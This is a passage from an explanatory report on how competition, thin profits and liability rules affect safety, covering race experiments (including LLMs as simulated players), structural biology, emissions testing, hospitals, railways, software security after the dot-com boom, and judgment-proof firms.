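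The rules of the game may also have encouraged players who were behind to be less careful. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only a winner's carelessness could do harm, so a player who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing unsafe work. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful alone.

#### More than two players

A month later, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues ran the same race with large language models as the players (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). In the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for the human players. Pham and colleagues also used two of the models to run 180 races among three to five companies.

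| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less careful as the field grew, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of companies. In the larger races, the companies divide a fixed 4 points per round, and each company that works safely gives up 1 point. If they all work safely, each gains a third of a point per round in a field of three and loses a fifth of a point in a field of five. Adding companies therefore also leaves each one with fewer points to cover safe work, much as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where more firms share the same money.

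It is also doubtful that the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than disliked it, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are weak evidence about how managers would behave in a crowded market.

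### Racing to publish

Scientists also compete on speed, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which provides scores for how well the structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure the quality of the work separately from its importance.

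"Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science" estimated how much attention each protein structure was likely to attract, using only facts that scientists would have known before starting. It then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking with those at the 10th. Teams were 60% more likely to race each other to solve the more promising structures. They finished more than two months sooner, and the finished structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

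Hill and Stein tested whether work on promising proteins is lower in quality because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at a group of federally funded researchers whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only about 20% of this group's structures appear in a journal, compared with over 80% of everyone else's, so these researchers have less reason to race. If difficulty were the explanation, the quality of their work on promising proteins should have dropped as much as everyone else's, but it dropped less. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

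Teams rushed even though second place was worth a good deal. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same field, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. A first-mover advantage apparently doesn't have to be overwhelming to make people hurry.

Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. The study's main weakness as evidence about safety is that a blurry protein structure harms nobody directly and can be fixed with a second experiment, which makes it easier to undo than an injury.

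### Selling leniency

Car owners want their cars to pass emissions tests, however much the cars pollute. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State, most of them garages, dealers and petrol stations. The state fixes the price of a test, so a station can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth over $2,000 a year.

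Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. After adjusting for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood, they found that each additional rival was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. About 93% of cars pass anyway, so this is a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect. They estimate that competition led stations to pass at least 39,000 cars that should have failed over four years.

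Several comparisons suggest cheating. Some organisations, such as police forces and universities, run stations only for their own vehicles and have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of rivals nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages, did not rise either.

A slightly stricter test was enough to remove any measurable effect of competition. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer shortly before the test, but this also resets the computer's own checks, and some of them stay incomplete until the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, which made cheating harder. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.25 points in the pass rate for the older cars, while the effect for the newer cars was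 about zero.

New stations faced conditions a little like those of a boom, since 40% of them closed in their first year and another 34% in their second. Their pass rates rose by 0.29 points with each rival, compared with 0.07 for established stations. With no rivals, a new station's pass rate was almost one point lower than an established station's. The new station became the more lenient of the two only with five or more rivals nearby, and just 6% of stations had that many. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the race to the bottom, but their estimates suggest that new stations, though more responsive to competition, were still stricter than established ones in most places.

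Stations choose where to open, and the places that attract many of them may differ from other places in ways that aren't in the data. Bennett and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that competition caused the leniency. They point to a similar pattern in credit ratings, which the borrower pays for. Ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market.

New York did enforce its rules. In 2010 it audited test stations nearly 7,000 times, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But stricter limits don't help much if mechanics can get round them. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

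### Competing for patients

Patients can see how long the wait is and whether the building is pleasant, but not how well a hospital protects patient records. *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* (Gaynor, Hydari and Telang, 2012) compares about 200 data breaches at American hospitals between 2006 and 2011 with the amount of local competition. It measures competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Five hospitals with equal shares give an index of 2,000, and four give 2,500.

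Hydari (2014), a summary of the same research, reports that a 100-point rise in the index was associated with 5% fewer breaches. If that effect compounds, a town with four equal hospitals would have about 23% fewer breaches than a town with five. The suggested explanation is that hospitals facing more competition move money from data protection to things patients notice.

That is a large effect to draw from 200 incidents. The study compares different places instead of following the same places as competition changed, and hospitals in competitive markets are often in big cities, where they may be more tempting targets. The number of reported breaches also depends on how hard each hospital looks for them. The result is suggestive but much less secure than the one for emissions tests.

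Patients do seem to react once they learn of a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2015), in *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security*, found that hospitals with more breached records over time had fewer admissions and outpatient visits. The effect was significant only in competitive markets, where patients could go elsewhere. This fits Hörner's argument that competition makes reputation matter more. But the loss of patients builds up only after the breaches, and a manager under pressure this year may not be thinking about it.

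Expert buyers may not reward security either. Marti (2024) found that American healthcare providers don't appear to choose their technology for security. They follow their purchasing groups or the local market leader, and hardly respond when somebody exposes a weakness in a product, even though their choice of product affects their risk of a breach.

In 2006 the National Health Service told family doctors in England to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals. By 2007, according to the American Economic Association, patients were moving towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better survival after heart attacks. The NHS, like New York's emissions programme, set the prices, so hospitals had to compete on quality. Unlike car owners in New York, who wanted a certificate, patients wanted to survive. Their moves gave hospitals a reason to try to become safer, but don't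 prove that they did.

### Railways, transport and nuclear power

Most of the evidence that competition did no harm comes from old industries that governments had recently opened to it. Since about 1980, many governments have sold their railways, let new companies run trains or stopped controlling freight rates. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) lists reasons these changes might make railways less safe. Inexperienced companies might enter, private owners might spend less on safety, and important information might get lost between the track's owner and the companies running trains.

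*The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) compares accidents after railway privatisation in Britain and Japan with the number expected if earlier trends had continued. It uses this comparison because accident rates had already been falling for years before privatisation.

| | Accidents expected from the old trend | Accidents observed | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1994–2003: fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
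| Britain, 1994–2003: other fatal accidents, such as a train hitting a track worker | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Japan, 1987–2006: all train accidents | 452 | 331 | −121 (70) |

All three numbers were below the trend, but only the middle difference is clearly more than chance. Fatal collisions are so rare that the British figures are also consistent with about eight more of them than the trend predicted. Deaths in these accidents were above the trend, at 59 compared with about 40, because 31 people died in one collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999.

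The journalist Christian Wolmar has argued from detailed accounts of Ladbroke Grove and another crash that neither would have happened under the old state railway. Evans, who also wrote the OECD report, accepts in it that this is plausible. But other accidents might have happened instead, and nobody can write a detailed account of an accident that privatisation prevented. The statistics are therefore preferable, though extending a trend gives only a guess about what would have happened without privatisation. Privatisation is also an imperfect test of competition, because many British passengers still had only one company on their route.

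Reviews of other kinds of transport reach similar conclusions. Elvik (2006), whose work Evans summarises, collected 25 studies of safety after governments removed economic controls: ten on aviation, 11 on road transport, two on railways and two on traffic moving between kinds of transport. Elvik found no sign that deregulation had made transport less safe. In a wider review, Egan and colleagues (2007) screened over 13,000 titles on privatisation in any industry and found 11 usable studies. They found no robust evidence that privatisation had increased injuries, and complained that the debate had taken place in "an empirical void".

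Governments usually deregulated prices but kept the safety rules, and they often hired more people to enforce them. According to the OECD, Britain's Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff in the 1980s, about 70 when privatisation began in 1994 and 200 by 2006. So the studies mostly tested competition together with stronger inspection, and they can't show what competition would have done on its own.

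Railway safety also depended on the firms' finances. American railways were in financial trouble in the 1960s and neglected their track, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. Savage (2003), whom Evans cites, found that deaths fell after the reforms of the 1970s and 1980. Deregulation let the railways earn more, and a stronger federal regulator made sure they spent some of it on track and trains. In this case, more commercial freedom improved safety by raising firms' profits, whereas competition in a boom often lowers them.

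Total casualties can rise even when railways become safer. Boyer (1989), another study that Evans cites, found that American deregulation moved a little freight from rail to road. Roads are more dangerous, so total casualties rose slightly.

Nuclear power is another case in which safety improved. After electricity deregulation, utilities sold about half of American reactors to independent power companies. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that changed hands with those that didn't, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved while output rose. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, so an owner who sells power at market prices has a strong reason to prevent faults. But a few large companies bought many of the reactors, and their experience of running several plants may explain part of the improvement. Ownership became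 more concentrated just as the market became more competitive, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Severe accidents are also too rare to compare, so Hausman relied on less serious events.

### Why the results differ

| Setting | Could buyers judge safety or quality? | Did buyers want it? | Was there an effective outside check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, after publication | Yes | No check on haste | Worse |
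| Emissions tests, older cars | Partly | No | Weak, because cheating was easy | Worse |
| Emissions tests, newer cars | Partly | No | Stronger | No clear change |
| American hospital records | Hardly | Yes | Unclear | Probably worse |
| English hospitals | Partly | Yes | Yes | Patients moved to better hospitals |
| Railways | Hardly | Yes | Yes | No worse |
| Nuclear plants | No | Yes | Yes | Better |

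Making safety visible helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for careful work. Electricity customers can't tell which reactor made their power, yet the reactors became safer. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, but scientists still rushed because they valued the credit for being first more than a better score. The presence of an effective outside check fits the results more closely than visibility does. The emissions tests are the best evidence for this, since the results differed under two versions of one rule while the stations, customers and rivals stayed the same. The other settings differ in so many ways that the pattern could have several explanations.

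None of the field studies covers a new market with plenty of cheap capital. Railways, hospitals and nuclear plants were mature industries with long safety records and few newcomers. Structural biology is also an established field, although each project is new. The games imitate a young technology but leave out customers, investors and bankruptcy. New York's test stations most resemble a boom market in one respect, because about three-quarters of new ones closed within two years, but they sold a standard service at a price the state had set.

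The reassuring results are the hardest to apply to a boom. Britain's Railway Inspectorate, which dates from 1840, had more than 150 years of experience by the time the government broke up British Rail. A new industry often has no inspectorate and no long accident record from which to draw a trend.

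## Releasing early and repairing later: software in the dot-com boom

Web software was a new industry of this kind in the 1990s, and no inspector looked at a browser before it went on sale. Unlike railway builders, software makers could also correct a fault after the sale by sending out a *patch*, a piece of code that replaces the faulty part in every copy. A firm that can repair its product cheaply has less reason to finish it before release.

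### Why software firms hurry

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that three features of software markets reward the firm that first gains many users. A program is worth more to each user when many others use it, which economists call a network effect. The first copy may cost millions to make and the next almost nothing, so competition on price alone would drive revenue towards zero. Switching to another program also takes time and money once users have learned one and bought add-ons for it. One firm therefore tends to win most of the market. Anderson thought it perfectly rational for a firm in such a market to decide that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

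Security can also drive developers away from a new platform, because strict access controls make their work harder. The platform's maker needs those developers, since users choose an operating system partly for the programs that run on it. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support, and why most programs for the more secure Windows NT ran with full administrator rights, which made its controls largely irrelevant.

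Buyers could have corrected this by paying more for secure products, but they couldn't tell which ones were secure. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. A software firm that spends money on security is like the owner of a good car, because customers won't pay extra for security they can't see.

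Independent evaluation should help, but under the main international scheme, the Common Criteria, software makers chose and paid their own evaluators. They could therefore look for a lenient one, as New York's car owners could when choosing a tester. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory.

### What early release costs, and who pays

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that can release a faulty product early or a better one later, and that also decides how much to invest in repairs after release. The main assumption is that a patch costs the same to produce whether the firm has a thousand customers or a million.

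Suppose a firm could remove ten faults by delaying a release for a month, at a cost of $2 million in lost sales. Patching each fault after release would cost the firm $50,000, and the ten faults together would cost users $3 million.

| | Release now | Wait a month |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $0 | $2.0 million |
| Patches | $0.5 million | $0 |
| *Total cost to the firm* | *$0.5 million* | *$2.0 million* |
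| Losses to users | $3.0 million | $0 |
| *Total cost to everyone* | *$3.5 million* | *$2.0 million* |

Releasing now saves the firm $1.5 million, but waiting would leave everyone together $1.5 million better off. The case for waiting is even stronger if the customers lost during the delay would buy a similar program from a rival, because the lost sales would then mostly be a transfer from one firm to another.

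Market size matters because patches are a fixed cost. A firm with a fifth of these sales would lose only $400,000 by waiting, but its patches would still cost $500,000, so it would wait. The larger firm releases a product with more faults because it can spread the cost of repairs over more customers. The cost of repairing a physical product rises with the number sold, and Arora, Caulkins and Telang find that market size then has no effect on quality. They also find that a software monopolist releases a product with more faults than a comparable maker of physical goods does, but invests more in supporting it afterwards.

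The paper's most surprising result is that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society. The invented example gives the opposite answer because it leaves out what users gain from having the product sooner. If a program costs $100 and is worth $150 to a customer, the firm has no reason to count the customer's $50 gain when deciding whether to delay. In the example, early release would be better overall if users gained more than $1.5 million from an extra month of use, beyond the price they paid. A faulty first version therefore does not by itself show that a firm released too early.

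A 2003 version of the paper adds a second firm. With a competitor, the firm whose product offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more faults at first, but it spends more on patches. Because a monopolist waits too long to release, some of this speed-up may benefit users.

If the firm in the example had to pay more than half of its users' $3 million in losses, its decision would change because waiting would be cheaper. Anderson describes a similar effect among banks. In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

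### Why patches protect poorly against attackers

A patch works well against a fault that annoys every user, since someone soon reports it. It is less reliable against an attacker, who needs only one fault that the maker hasn't found. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic, and the correct figures make the point stronger.)

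Anderson sees two partial solutions. A single change, such as a new compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program), may remove a whole class of bugs. Or designers can make the security-critical part small enough to check thoroughly. Both are easier before a product has millions of users and thousands of add-ons that depend on its design.

Users also have to install the patch. Microsoft repaired the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack in May 2017 (Jo, 2017, *The effect of competition intensity on software security*), but the attack still reached hospitals in England and telecoms and energy companies in Spain.

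### Netscape and Microsoft

Netscape, the leading browser company of the mid-1990s, encrypted card numbers so that customers could shop online. On 17 September 1995, Goldberg announced in *Netscape SSL implementation cracked!* that he and David Wagner, a fellow student at Berkeley, had worked out how the browser chose its secret keys. Each key depended only on the time of day and two numbers that the computer assigns to running programs.

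In January 1996, the two students, Goldberg and Wagner, explained in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* that an attacker with an account on the same Unix computer could look up the two program numbers and learn the time to within a second. That left a million possible microseconds to try, which took about 25 seconds. An attacker elsewhere on the network had more to guess but could still break the encryption within minutes. The American version's claimed 128-bit security would have made trying every key hopeless, but its keys contained at most 47 bits of real uncertainty.

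Jim Bidzos of the encryption company RSA Data Security told Goldberg and Wagner that he had offered to review the browser's security before its first release, and that Netscape had declined. Such a review might have caught the flaw. After the announcement, Netscape moved fast. By 25 September, Karlton (1995), a Netscape engineer, had posted the code that generated the starting numbers so that anyone could inspect it. On the same day his colleague ElGamal, in *Random seed* (1995), asked outside experts to help check the repair. Netscape also offered users up to $1,000 for each bug they found, according to Safari Books Online's *Implementation Flaws*. But Goldberg and Wagner complained that the company still kept its other security-critical code closed.

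Competition from Microsoft's browser probably didn't cause this flaw, because Netscape released the faulty version 1.1 before the first version of Internet Explorer came out in August 1995. The episode is better evidence about a young firm entering a new market, and about how quickly publicity can make such a firm accept outside checks.

The rivalry did speed up later releases. Debby Meredith, who headed Netscape's browser development, recalled in July 1997 that the company had added a feature called Netcaster about three-quarters of the way through work on Communicator 4.0. It had not been in the specification, but Microsoft was considering something similar and, she said, "We wanted to preempt them." The first version of Netcaster performed poorly. Netscape's browser division also had only 50 testers for its 110 software engineers in mid-1998, while Microsoft usually assigned a tester to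 each developer. Microsoft's internet teams shortened their schedules too, but they reviewed more code than the company's other teams to catch bugs early.

Both companies released unfinished "beta" versions to get users' comments. IT World Canada describes how Microsoft built Internet Explorer 3 in small stages, each with its own design and testing, and revised it as comments came in. *Product-Development Practices That Work*, a study of internet software projects, found no link between an early beta and lower productivity. A beta can therefore be a form of testing, but only if users know that the product is unfinished and don't trust it with anything important. None of this evidence compares the number of security flaws before and after the rivalry began, so harm to security is plausible but unmeasured.

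### Do competitors patch faster?

Researchers have better measurements of how competition affects repair. In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) studied how long software firms took to patch vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. Several firms often have the same vulnerability, for example because they use the same code, so the researchers could compare flaws that affected many firms with flaws that affected few.

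An earlier version of *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* distinguishes two kinds of pressure on firms to patch their software. When one firm releases a patch, attackers can learn of the flaw and exploit it in the products of every firm that hasn't yet patched. This threat of disclosure brought patches forward by about 24 days. Customers can also compare a slow firm with a direct competitor, and this brought patches forward by 52 days on average. The published version (2010) also found both effects. Even a firm in a different market can speed up another firm's patch if their products share the same flaw.

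This is the best evidence that rivalry can speed up one part of safety practice. It is only about repair, so the same firms may also have been releasing products with more faults. A 10% increase in a product's sales was also associated with a patch about 2.5 days earlier. This fits the idea that a patch costs the same to develop however many customers use it, and it suggests that customers of small newcomers wait longer. The data cover 2000 to 2003, mostly after the crash.

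Jo found the opposite pattern among web browsers. In a sample of 586 vulnerabilities from 2007 to 2016, a firm released its patch about five days sooner when it had one fewer competitor. Browsers are free, so firms compete on quality, and in Jo's model each firm's share of the users willing to switch depends on its security relative to its rivals'. If no users are loyal, each of *n* firms invests in proportion to √(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.50 for two firms, 0.43 for four and 0.30 for ten. With more rivals, the same improvement wins fewer users. A monopolist invests nothing because its users have nowhere else to go. Loyal users also weaken the incentive, and if half of all users would never switch, every firm invests 29% less.

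The data also support this last point, since a very dominant browser maker patched more slowly than a less dominant one facing the same number of rivals. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), which uses data from 2009 to 2018, reports results in the same direction. But about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities in the earlier sample were in Internet Explorer, so the estimate from that sample may depend heavily on how Microsoft behaved.

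The two sets of results can both be right. Arora, Forman and colleagues counted the firms that shared a flaw, while Jo counted all the firms in the market, whether or not they had the same flaw. A rival with the same flaw puts a firm under direct pressure, because the rival's patch helps attackers and gives customers something to compare the firm's response with. An extra rival without the flaw doesn't create this pressure, and may only reduce what the firm can earn by being secure.

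### Microsoft changes course

Attackers made the weakness of Windows obvious in the years after the crash. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) names three attacks that led the company to change its policy: "I Love You", which spread by email in 2000, and Code Red and Nimda, two worms of 2001. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another.

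On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent all full-time employees a memo, which The Register printed in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates called trustworthy computing the highest priority for all the company's work. When employees had to choose between adding features and resolving security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register was sceptical because the change to the Outlook email program that Gates cited as a good example had, in its view, taken "years of grinding public humiliation". The analyst Cherry noted in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002) that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance because it came from the top.

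This time Microsoft did stop work. One of its managers told DevX, a site for software developers, that about four people trained 8,500 others to write secure code in the last week of January, filling a conference room ten times. The Windows division then stopped writing new code for its next server system for all of February, according to Directions on Microsoft (2002), an independent analyst firm. Staff began with threat models, which describe how an attacker might get in. If all 8,500 worked on security for the month, the halt took about 700 person-years. By comparison, Netscape's whole browser division had about 240 people in 1998.

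The halt may also have delayed the product. In March, Cherry reported in *Windows .NET Server Delayed* (2002) that Microsoft had put off the release to the end of the year. Microsoft hinted that security was the reason, but Cherry thought other development problems might have contributed. By January 2003, Microsoft planned to launch in April, according to CRN's *Gates Memo*. The product, renamed Windows Server 2003, had safer default settings and other design changes, which Microsoft described in an announcement that month.

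It is harder to say how much safer customers became. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned within days of the memo that progress towards trustworthiness is hard to measure. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a Windows flaw also present in Windows Server 2003, so the review had missed at least one serious fault. The most lasting result was probably the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of procedures to catch security problems during development instead of adding protection at the end. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* calls it the most visible response to the memo.

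Ten years later, *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing, Security Still Priority 10 Years Later* (Rashid, 2012) reported that security experts inside and outside Microsoft said Windows had become much harder to break into. A former employee wrote in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that the memo had helped security staff stand up to colleagues who cared mainly about revenue and growth. Both accounts describe a change in the company's conduct, but neither measures harm per use or compares Microsoft with other software makers.

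#### Attacks, customers or dominance?

The timing of Gates's memo fits the attacks much better than it fits Microsoft's dominance. Gates mentioned the recent viruses and the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and Microsoft had started an earlier security programme that same autumn. Dominance can't explain the timing, because the company already dominated desktop computing when it sold Windows 95 and 98, and Netscape had merged with America Online in 1999, almost three years before the memo.

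Customers gave Microsoft a commercial reason to respond. The company wanted to sell .NET, its new system for web services, and Gates worried that some companies were slow to do business online because existing systems weren't good enough. He wrote that new features "won't matter unless customers trust our software". By Anderson's reasoning, Microsoft had once needed to please developers above all, but by 2002 it had the developers and had to persuade corporate buyers to trust it with their business. *Securing Windows Server 2003* reports that Mike Nash, who ran Microsoft's security unit, told eWeek that customers were asking why there were so many vulnerabilities.

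Microsoft's dominance probably made its response less expensive. In the invented example, the firm released early because a month's delay would cost $2 million in sales. If locked-in customers would still buy a month later, the delay might cost only $1 million. The firm would then wait if it expected to bear, through lost trust or contracts, more than a sixth of its users' losses, instead of more than half. Worms and angry customers also raised the share of users' losses that Microsoft bore.

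This explanation is based on one company, and much of the evidence comes from the company itself, so it can't show whether a smaller firm would have done the same after similar attacks. The former employee in BetaNews thought that in 2012 security staff at some other companies were still having the arguments that Gates's memo had ended at Microsoft.

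## What happens to safety when most firms fail

Microsoft could afford to stop writing Windows code for a month, and it expected to be in business long enough to win back its customers' trust. A start-up in a boom may have enough money for a year and roughly an even chance of lasting five years, which affects how much it will spend on preventing accidents. If it closes, someone else has to look after its products and its customers' data.

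### Firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause

A court can order a firm to pay for an accident, but it can't collect more than the firm owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this limit affects precautions. A *judgment-proof firm* has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, so liability only partly deters it.

Suppose a product has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $300,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution prevents $1 million of expected harm a year, more than three times its cost. But a firm with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, however large the judgment. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves the firm an expected $50,000 a year, so it doesn't take the precaution. The precaution is worth the cost to the firm only if the firm has at least $30 million to lose.

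The firm may also sell a product that should not be on the market. Without the precaution, the product causes $2 million of expected harm a year, of which the firm expects to pay $100,000. The firm therefore has reason to keep selling it if yearly profit before that payment is more than $100,000.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Taking the precaution frees the firm from liability altogether, so it saves 2% of its assets instead of 1%, and $15 million in assets is enough to make the precaution worthwhile. However, the court has to know what proper care would have been. Baumann and Heine note in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* that courts often can't verify whether a firm put enough effort into research and development, and a new product may have no accepted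 standard of testing.

Venture funding makes the problem worse because of limited liability: shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A fund with stakes in 30 start-ups holds them as separate companies, so the victims of one have no claim on the other 29. Secured lenders usually collect before accident victims do, which leaves the victims even less. Delay also weakens liability. If a claim takes five years to reach court and firms close at the dot-com rate of 14% a year, the firm has a 47% chance of surviving to pay, which reduces the $50,000 saving to about $24,000.

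High share prices can also make firms more careful, because if an accident bankrupts a firm, its shareholders lose the value of its prospects as well as its cash. Suppose investors value a start-up with $5 million in the bank at $50 million, and its managers believe them. The precaution is then worth $500,000 to the owners, and they should buy it. If the valuation later collapses, they have much less reason to keep paying for it, although customers may still be using the product. By this reasoning, firms could be more careless just after a crash than at the height of the boom.

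### Insurance and richer owners

Insurance could restore the incentive to take care, but poor firms have little reason to buy it. If a firm with $5 million in assets insures itself against a $100 million liability, 95% of its premium covers losses it would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. Whether this makes firms more careful depends on whether the insurer can see what precautions they take.

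| Firm | Yearly saving from the $300,000 precaution | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million in assets, no insurance | $50,000 | No |
| $50 million in assets, no insurance | $500,000 | Yes |
| Fully insured, premium reflects the risk | $1 million | Yes |
| Fully insured, same premium for everyone | Nothing | No |

Shavell expects insurers to reward safety devices more readily than good conduct, because they can check that a device is there but can't easily tell how well a firm trains its staff. Software testing is probably hard for them to assess too. Insurers of a new technology also have few past accidents to calculate a premium from.

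A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before entering the market. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares this policy with compulsory insurance. Compulsory insurance works better when insurers can observe how careful firms are. When they can't, an asset requirement may be better, because it keeps out the firms with the least to lose without making the others less careful.

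Both policies can also keep out firms whose products would do more good than harm. In the example, a fair premium for full cover without the precaution is $2 million a year, or 40% of the firm's assets. A start-up might eventually earn far more than that but be unable to pay the premium before its first sale.

Another remedy is to make a richer owner liable for a poor firm's accidents, which Shavell thinks can reduce risk if the owner can control the firm. Some owners have a reason to step in even without such a law. An accident at one start-up may frighten customers away from similar companies owned by the same fund, or damage a well-known parent company's reputation. But a fund that expects half of its companies to fail anyway may not watch any of them closely.

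### Airlines with thin profits

American airlines have to report both their accounts and their accidents, so researchers can test whether weak finances reduce safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. It compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of sales. Using the previous year's margin ensures that the cost of an accident doesn't lower the margin it is compared with.

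A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is only marginally significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. The link is therefore unlikely to exist mainly because some airlines have managers who are good at both safety and making money.

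Among the smaller airlines, the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. The accident data are too sparse to prove that size matters, but the difference is clear in reports of dangerous incidents that stopped short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents. At large ones, higher profits went with more reports, though this may be because airlines that take safety seriously report more incidents.

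Rose's results are consistent with Shavell's theory, but also with the simpler explanation that an airline short of cash postpones maintenance. Rose could not tell these explanations apart. Regulators may also have watched the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut corners. Even the "small" airlines in the sample were large compared with most start-ups.

In a later study, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The university reports that he found the highest accident risk at airlines very close to their profit targets. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its target, in either direction, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. Airlines doing much worse than in the recent past were therefore safer than those about to meet their goals. Rose's and Madsen's findings may both be right, because Rose measured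 profit itself and Madsen measured distance from a target. If start-ups behave similarly, which neither study tested, they might be most tempted to skip a check just before a funding round or a promised launch date.

### When accidents became expensive

American employers faced a sudden rise in liability early in the twentieth century. Mark Aldrich of Smith College writes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (2001) that accidents had cost employers little until then. An employer could usually avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the victim was partly to blame. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of fatal accidents led to any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

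In 1908 Congress sharply limited the defences that interstate railways could use when sued over workers' injuries and deaths. The cost to a railway of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000, so a device that prevented one death a year saved ten times as much money as before. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed laws requiring payments to injured workers at fixed rates, without a lawsuit. Large firms in railways, mining and manufacturing then put guards on machines, set up safety departments and, in 1913, founded the National Safety Council to share information. In the steel industry, deaths fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–1913 to 0.13 in 1937–1939. Aldrich also attributes some of the improvement in factory safety to electric power and to lower staff turnover, since new workers have more accidents.

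Small companies improved much less. They paid essentially the same insurance premium whatever their accident record, like the firm in the last row of the table. Many of them could probably have paid $2,000 for a death, so their case shows the effect of badly designed insurance more than the effect of small assets. It also shows that requiring firms to buy insurance is not enough if the premium does not depend on what they do.

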